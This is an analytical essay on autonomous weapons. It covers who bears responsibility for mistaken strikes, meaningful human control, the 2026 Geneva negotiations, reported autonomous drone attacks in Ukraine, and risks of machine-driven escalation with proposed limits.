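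In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think it matters more whether these weapons distribute risk fairly than whether someone is to blame for every death. That is a good argument if the robots endanger civilians less than soldiers would and the government regulates the robots' design, but it offers little to the farmer's family if they want an explanation and compensation. To address compensation, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes in *War Torts* (2016) holding states accountable for serious violations by autonomous weapons, even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. In the truck case, that seems more useful than looking for someone to imprison.

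### When the supervisor takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has the opposite worry, that people will blame someone who had little control. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can take the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

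In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. They did not charge Uber, although federal investigators had also criticised its safety culture. The driver was partly at fault, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had given her a monotonous job that people are known to do badly.

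In the truck case, the record would show that the supervisor received a report with a picture and raised no objection. To a reader who had not seen the other five reports, this would look like approval. A fair investigation would ask how many competent supervisors would have stopped the attack under the same conditions, and about one in three would have. However, Elish's argument does not justify excusing every supervisor. If the supervisor in the truck case had opened the picture, seen a driver and done nothing, he would be to blame.

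The supervisor could also have halted all 40 robots when six reports arrived at once. Whether he should have done so depends on his orders and training. A commander who expects supervisors to halt the robots in such cases has to tell them beforehand that they won't get into trouble for stopping an attack that turns out to be correct.

### What would count as meaningful control

Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over weapons but often leave the phrase vague. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what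 it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

In the truck case, tracing succeeded fairly well because the commander knew the error rate and could understand that he was responsible for where he sent the robots. He wanted to destroy enemy machines and spare civilians, but tracking failed in this instance because the software did not respond to the presence of a civilian. One mistake doesn't prove that the system lacked meaningful control, since human soldiers also make mistakes. But an 8% error rate on a road full of trucks would be strong evidence that it lacked such control.

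This account explains why a person at a screen is not enough for human control. It also allows control without constant supervision, for example over a naval gun that fires only at fast missiles in an empty sector. Its main weakness is that tracking is a matter of degree, and a weapons tester can't use the account to determine what error rate is low enough.

The chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons gave a more practical list of requirements in his April 2026 summary, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. He called for a responsible chain of command, effects that people can anticipate and control, mission settings that the system can't significantly change, timely deactivation, and a defined area of operation. The brigade in the truck case could claim to have met most of these requirements. The harvest traffic is clearly a problem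 only under the requirement that people can anticipate the effects.

In the JURIST commentary, the lawyer Elliot Winter thinks the list includes too little about a person's ability to intervene, and considers it safest to keep weapons under an operator's direct control. But nobody can directly control 40 robots at once, so his preference would rule out this kind of battle. Requiring robots to wait for a supervisor to open the picture before attacking a slow vehicle would be less restrictive, and would probably have saved the farmer. It would also make those attacks semi-autonomous.

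### The records an investigation needs

Investigators can assign responsibility only if they can reconstruct what each person knew. For the truck case, they would need the following records:

- the pictures and other sensor data that the software used, with the probabilities it gave
- the exact software version, and the settings with the name of whoever approved them
- what the supervisor's screen displayed, including the other five reports, and every button he pressed
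- the times at which each machine and person sent and received messages
- the test reports, the conditions of approval and the brigade's messages about the road

A recording of the supervisor's screen matters because a picture that reached his computer may never have been displayed. The clocks on the robot and the supervisor's computer also have to agree. If the robot's clock is 15 seconds off, investigators may be unable to tell whether an objection arrived before the shot.

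A neural network can't explain its decision as a soldier could. But if someone has kept the same version of the network, engineers can run it on the recorded picture, then remove the nets and check whether it still classifies the truck as a UGV. The robot should also send a copy of its key data to another machine before it fires. Sending a 100-kilobyte picture over an unjammed 2-megabit-per-second link takes less than half a second.

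International rules on such records may remain weak. The expert group's July 2026 draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, as the ICRC's working paper notes. The final version dropped all four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

### What the Geneva conference decided

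The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

Support for binding rules had grown quickly. The UN General Assembly had asked the convention's members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". During the March session, the number of states that wanted to start negotiating rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, 70 of them among the convention's 128 members. By the middle of the review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a General Assembly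 committee to negotiate an instrument, according to the ICRC statement quoted by Anews, though not all of them necessarily wanted it to be binding.

The members decide by consensus, so a majority was not enough. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and the United States also wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also shows that China supported developing rules through consensus, while Britain wanted a mandate with broad support and didn't ask for a treaty. Austria warned that "another deliberative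 mandate will not solve any outstanding issues".

Turkey opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. According to the United Nations transcript of the September session, it also said that the text allows autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised earlier. On that reading, the brigade commander's order might provide enough human control over the robots in the valley.

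The expert report that the conference considered was already weaker than its drafts. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and the document list of UNODA, the UN disarmament office, shows a revised draft dated 3 September, one day before adoption. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States. It reports that the final text no longer covers design and development, and refers only to humanitarian law instead of all international law. The text still requires human judgement and control.

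A change to the description of an autonomous weapon could widen its scope. Earlier drafts required the weapon and its technological parts to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they operate together. The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording might include sensors that can merely contribute to an attack. In a battle between robots, a scout drone that supplies target data to an armed robot might then count as part of the weapon and need a legal review. The chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old.

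At the review conference, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement (NetNewsLedger, *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*, 2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop" (Yeni Safak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The United States was among those opposing a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

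The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports. Both reactions are reasonable, because the group now has to develop an instrument rather than a list of elements for one, but the states that resisted binding rules can still block such rules. Even if the members adopted a new protocol in 2028, it would take effect only six months after 20 states accepted it and would bind only the states that joined.

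### What the proposals would allow against machines

The ICRC's working paper proposes two additions that would affect machine battles directly. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target descriptions represent people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

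The ICRC explains the second restriction with the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target during that trip, but if it has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes, the attack hits a civilian object. A tank's status is much less likely to change.

| Target | Existing law | ICRC proposal for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Armed enemy UGV | Lawful | Allowed |
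| Enemy tank with a crew | Lawful | Allowed |
| Commercial quadcopter scouting for an army | Lawful while it does so | Unclear |
| Civilian truck carrying ammunition to the front | Lawful while it does so | Forbidden |
| Enemy soldier on foot | Lawful unless wounded or surrendering | Forbidden |

The proposal would leave most fights between military robots legal, along with attacks on tanks whose crews would die, though all these attacks would still have to meet the rules on proportionality and precautions. Commercial equipment is harder to classify. An army's Mavic quadcopter is the same model that civilian photographers use, so its military character may come from its use rather than its nature. If so, the proposal would forbid autonomous attacks on some of the most common machines over the front in Ukraine, unless the negotiators wrote a clearer definition.

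Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, takes a similar position. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the coalition wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Supervised attacks on military machines could remain lawful under that approach too.

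Restricting the targets would not have saved the farmer, because the software misidentified his truck as a military UGV, a target the ICRC would allow. In 2021 the ICRC also recommended limiting where and for how long armies use these weapons, including keeping them away from civilians. A binding rule of that kind would have applied to the valley road, but to follow it the brigade would still have needed to know that the harvest had begun.

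## Whether machine battles would spare people or widen wars

Rules that let machines attack other machines would save the most lives if such attacks replaced fighting between people. The hopeful argument is that if both armies gave robots the jobs that get soldiers killed, such as carrying ammunition, clearing mines and storming trenches, most of the losses at the front would be machines. A side that had lost its machines would know that its soldiers would die for nothing against the enemy's machines, so it would negotiate, and the war would end with far fewer dead.

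Mykola Zinkevych, the Ukrainian robot commander, told Kottasová and colleagues that "Human life is priceless, whereas robots do not bleed." He added that Ukraine will never have more soldiers than Russia and needs technology to compensate. In April 2026 President Zelenskyy said that robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months, and that each mission had saved a life.

Robots save soldiers' lives, but 22,000 is far too high an estimate of the number saved. If a soldier had a 1% chance of dying on each of the 22,000 missions, robots would have saved about 220 lives, and with a 5% chance about 1,100. Without robots, commanders would have considered some of these missions too dangerous to carry out. Nearly all these robots were under remote control, so their record provides little evidence of what autonomy would add.

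Much of the danger comes from other uncrewed systems. Robert Tollast, the RUSI analyst, told Kottasová and colleagues that observation by aerial drones has made movement near the front almost deadly. Ukraine's defence ministry wants a "kill zone" 15 to 20 kilometres deep in which drones and robots operate non-stop. A supply robot that crosses such a zone spares a soldier a risk that was much smaller before both armies had so many drones.

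### Why the losing side might send people

Governments usually give in when they expect the losses from further fighting to outweigh the value of what they are fighting for. Replacing a thousand robots takes money and time, but their loss leaves the government in power, the army intact and the disputed land in the same hands. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that states coerce each other through the "power to hurt". On that view, a victory over machines matters mainly because the winner's machines could next attack people or things they value.

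If two governments agreed beforehand to accept the result of a robot battle, the loser would have strong reasons to break the agreement, and nobody could enforce it except by fighting.

The war in Ukraine offers little evidence that people stop fighting when machines do badly. Zinkevych thinks Russia is behind in ground robots, yet Russia has kept sending infantry. Ukraine turned to robots because it was short of soldiers, and it still sends soldiers to hold positions that robots have cleared.

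The argument that machine battles would spare people is stronger at sea than on land. In 2023 Russia moved much of its Black Sea Fleet away from Sevastopol after attacks by Ukrainian missiles and uncrewed boats. Ukraine did not have to put anyone on the water to make the fleet leave, and Russia could not have used infantry to hold the water. On land, a side without robots can still hide soldiers in cellars and make the enemy search for them.

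### The people behind the machines

A side that is losing a machine battle can also attack the people who keep the enemy's machines running. If a crew launches ten drones a day and would take two weeks to replace, killing the crew prevents 140 launches, while shooting down one drone prevents one attack. Crews are also lawful targets wherever they are, so commanders have a strong reason to look for them.

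Both sides in Ukraine hunt each other's drone operators. Russia's Rubicon, a drone unit set up in 2024, has made this one of its main tasks. The Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal reported in a headline that Ukrainian forces had destroyed six Russian drone launch points in Pokrovsk, where Russians had been using cafés and libraries. The claim comes from one side and doesn't mention casualties, but it shows how hunting drone crews can lead to attacks on civilian buildings.

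Autonomy could move some of the people who operate and maintain military robots out of the enemy's reach. A supervisor with a satellite link can work hundreds of kilometres away, but someone still has to change batteries, load weapons and repair damage much closer to the machines. One robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days needed service every 48 hours.

Factories are further from the front, but an army that can't destroy robots as fast as the enemy builds them will want to attack production. On 1 July 2025 Ukrainian drones hit the Kupol plant in Izhevsk, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The plant makes air-defence systems and attack drones. The regional governor said the strike killed three people and injured dozens.

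Civilians can die even when software aims at an object. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that operators sent the drone towards the petrol station and its software then chose the exact target, probably propane tanks. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and its debris killed the three people.

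If this is right, the drone was fully autonomous at the end of its flight. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage of this and other drones, but a lack of communication antennas. The missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot was steering, but they don't show what the software had selected. The findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, so independent examination of the wreckage would make them more reliable.

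### The reported test near Chasiv Yar

Autonomous drones may already have killed soldiers. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, told New Scientist that a Ukrainian unit had launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. They flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, then entered a "Terminator mode" in which software searched for targets and attacked them. The drones had no data link, so nobody could watch or stop them.

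The evidence for this is weak. Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but did not oversee the test, and there is no recording of the attacks, according to HuffPost Greece. The unit later sent piloted drones, which found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck. The unit concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them, but so close to the front, artillery or ordinary drones could have hit them instead.

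The date is uncertain too. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test around mid-2024, when Russia was attacking Chasiv Yar. But Kokhanovskyy said it took place during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, and the main one around Bakhmut was in 2023, though he may have meant a smaller counter-attack. The article adds that Kyiv has not confirmed the test.

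Kokhanovskyy says Ukraine never used the method more widely. 24 Kanal reports that Ukraine's rules require a person to make the final decision to attack, though HuffPost Greece says the government is discussing with manufacturers whether to relax them. An officer in the Third Army Corps said his unit's drones lock onto targets and steer themselves over the last metres, but do not choose targets without an operator.

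About three targets for ten drones would be a modest result, and UNIAN, citing Ars Technica, points out that nobody knows whether pilots would have done better. The test still matters for the argument that machine battles would spare people. Kokhanovskyy also works on software for intercepting Shaheds, and the same methods can train a drone to search for aircraft, trucks or people. An army whose autonomous machines had beaten the enemy's could then send them after soldiers.

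### Do cheap losses make wars easier to start?

Deaths among a country's own soldiers can turn its public against a war. If leaders expect to lose only machines, they may be more willing to use force. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reviews research that gives this argument some support. Studies by Kreps (2014) and by Walsh and Schulzke (2018) found that Americans were more likely to support sending drones than crewed aircraft, and other researchers found the same preference among presidents and security officials.

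People who support a drone mission may not support an invasion. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler (2009) suggest that the public cares more about a war's aims and chances of success than about casualties. Governments also have to consider a war's financial cost and what the enemy might do to their cities. The prospect of casualties did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022 with a very large force of soldiers. Losing robots instead of soldiers would probably have the most effect on decisions about small operations, such as patrols near a disputed border or single strikes.

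But a lost machine may be easier to ignore. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is imperfect because the jet was the second loss in two months, and Russia may have run out of patience. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million, the United States replied with a cyberattack.

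### What officers did after losing a drone

Lin-Greenberg tested this difference with 28 people who had military experience. He randomly assigned them to seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. The scenarios differed only in the aircraft, which was a remotely controlled Predator drone for four teams and a crewed MC-12 whose four crew members had died for the other three.

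| What the team did | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, only if easy | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the conflict | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams choosing strikes would be exactly the three with the crewed aircraft would have been 1 in 35. That is strong evidence for such a small experiment. The discussions also differed in tone. Players joked about the drone, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator."

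Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar case. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

These results apply best to a single incident before a war. The players were American, faced no live opponent and lost one unarmed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response if they seriously weakened a state's forces. Losing hundreds of robots in a day of battle might have that effect.

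Milder responses could also encourage more attacks. Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame in which leaders were more likely to shoot down drones when they expected no retaliation. If two rivals have four incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 5% chance of starting a war, the chance of war that year is about 19%. If drones reduce the risk per incident to 1% but raise the number of incidents to 12, the chance falls to about 11%. With 24 incidents, it rises to about 21%, slightly higher than with crewed aircraft.

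### How machines could start an exchange that nobody ordered

In Lin-Greenberg's games, people had time to decide whether to retaliate. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which autonomous systems could act before people did, and their speed led to unintended escalation. Players also used different autonomy settings to show resolve. The researchers concluded that crewed systems may deter an enemy better, and that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

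The wargame is evidence that such escalation is possible, but one game can't show how likely it is. The autonomy settings are also an odd signal. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that an opponent can't readily verify whether a machine is autonomous or remotely controlled. A government could claim to have handed control to software when it hadn't, or hand it over without the enemy noticing.

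An unwanted exchange could begin with one mistake. Suppose two fleets of armed drones patrol opposite sides of a border in peacetime, with orders to return fire. One drone's software mistakes a turn for an attack and shoots. Two seconds later the other side's software replies, and two seconds after that the first side replies again. Each program follows its orders. How far the fighting grows depends on how many shots each shot provokes:

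| Average shots in reply to each shot | Total after 10 seconds | Total after 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 2 | About 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 63 | 2,047 |

If each shot draws fewer than one reply on average, the exchange dies out by itself. If each draws two, the robots will already have fired 63 shots by the time a supervisor who needs ten seconds to understand and stop the exchange can do so. The fleets would probably run out of weapons before firing 2,047 shots, but by then commanders might believe that a real attack had begun and send other forces.

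Escalation can start without any shooting. If each side's software moves its drones closer whenever the other side's come closer, both fleets can end up within firing range even though neither government wanted a confrontation. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) warns that combat faster than human control would also make wars harder to end. After agreeing to a ceasefire, both governments would still have to get the order to every machine, including those without a radio link.

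CNAS's 2024 report notes that few major wars have begun through accidents between ships or aircraft, which gives some reason for calm. But people can also escalate because of a false alarm. In August 1964, partly because of false radar returns, American forces in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a second North Vietnamese attack that seems never to have happened. The United States responded by entering the war directly. Its leaders had hours to check the reports, so extra time helps only if someone uses it to question such reports.

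Newer research has not settled how great the danger is. CSIS ran wargames with experienced players as a randomised trial, and its *Algorithmic Stability* is sceptical of untested claims about instability. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis. They argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate and call for experiments to find out. Their results may not apply to patrol drones, because the AI players were making decisions for whole governments.

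### The stock market crash of 2010

Writers who fear a "flash war" often compare it to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. In *Flash War*, a personal blog post, Lewis puts the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion and notes that shares in the consulting company Accenture briefly sold for a penny. He attributes the crash to trading programs battling each other.

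The official report by the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, gives a more complicated account. A large investor used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion in an already volatile market. Fast trading programs bought many of them and resold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Then the exchange's software paused trading in these contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

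Each trading program followed sensible rules, but together they did something nobody wanted, and the same could happen in a machine battle. However, no authority can pause two hostile armies at once, as an exchange can pause trading for everyone, and governments can't reverse a missile strike the way exchanges cancelled many of the absurd trades.

Other differences make a flash war less likely than the comparison suggests. Trading programs all reacted to the same prices within fractions of a second, but a ground robot reacts only to what its sensors detect and may need minutes to reach an opponent. Hills would also slow the fighting, as would robots running out of ammunition. A flash war would matter much less in Ukraine, where both sides already want to destroy each other's machines, than in a crisis between countries still at peace.

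### Hotlines, zones and limits on retaliation

A direct line between military headquarters would be too slow to stop a 20-second exchange, but it could prevent escalation afterwards. If one side's software had failed, it could say so before the other sent crewed aircraft. CNAS's 2024 report found that the United States and China were not using such links the way Washington and Moscow had in the Cold War, because China treated them as a reward for good behaviour. That makes the links unreliable in an emergency, when relations are likely to be at their worst.

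Areas closed to armed uncrewed systems would give people more time before the machines meet. Two drones flying towards each other at 50 metres per second each would close a 30-kilometre gap in five minutes, while two ground robots driving at 20 kilometres per hour each would take 45 minutes. Each side can also use radar to check where the other's machines are, if the machines are large enough to detect.

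CNAS also proposes a signal for a state to send when it loses control of a machine, shared radio frequencies for contact with crewed ships and aircraft, and a promise not to blind machines' navigation sensors. The loss-of-control signal could prevent a war if the other side believed it. An attacker could also send it falsely, so the sender would need to give the other side permission to disable the machine.

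Agreements of this kind have a mixed record. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea made collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe but did not end them. India and China agreed to restrict weapons along their border, and when their troops clashed in 2020 they fought with fists and clubs. People still died, though probably fewer than with guns. CNAS expects that in a serious crisis either side might set aside the rules CNAS has proposed. Its draft lets the two sides suspend every rule except the ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft and underwater vessels.

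Limits on automatic retaliation would address the exchange more directly. Software could shoot down an incoming weapon on its own but would need a person's approval to attack whatever launched it. Most replies would then destroy only the incoming weapon and provoke no response, keeping the average number of further replies to each one below one. A stricter rule would also require approval before machines cross a border or attack anything with people aboard.

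CNAS lists emergency firing rules among the things outsiders can't readily check, so an opponent couldn't easily verify such a limit. A government may still have good reason to adopt it alone, since the limit prevents the government's own software from turning a false alarm into a war. In a real attack, however, an approval that takes 20 seconds gives the enemy's launchers 20 more seconds to fire, and a navy that expects the first salvo to decide the battle may refuse to wait.
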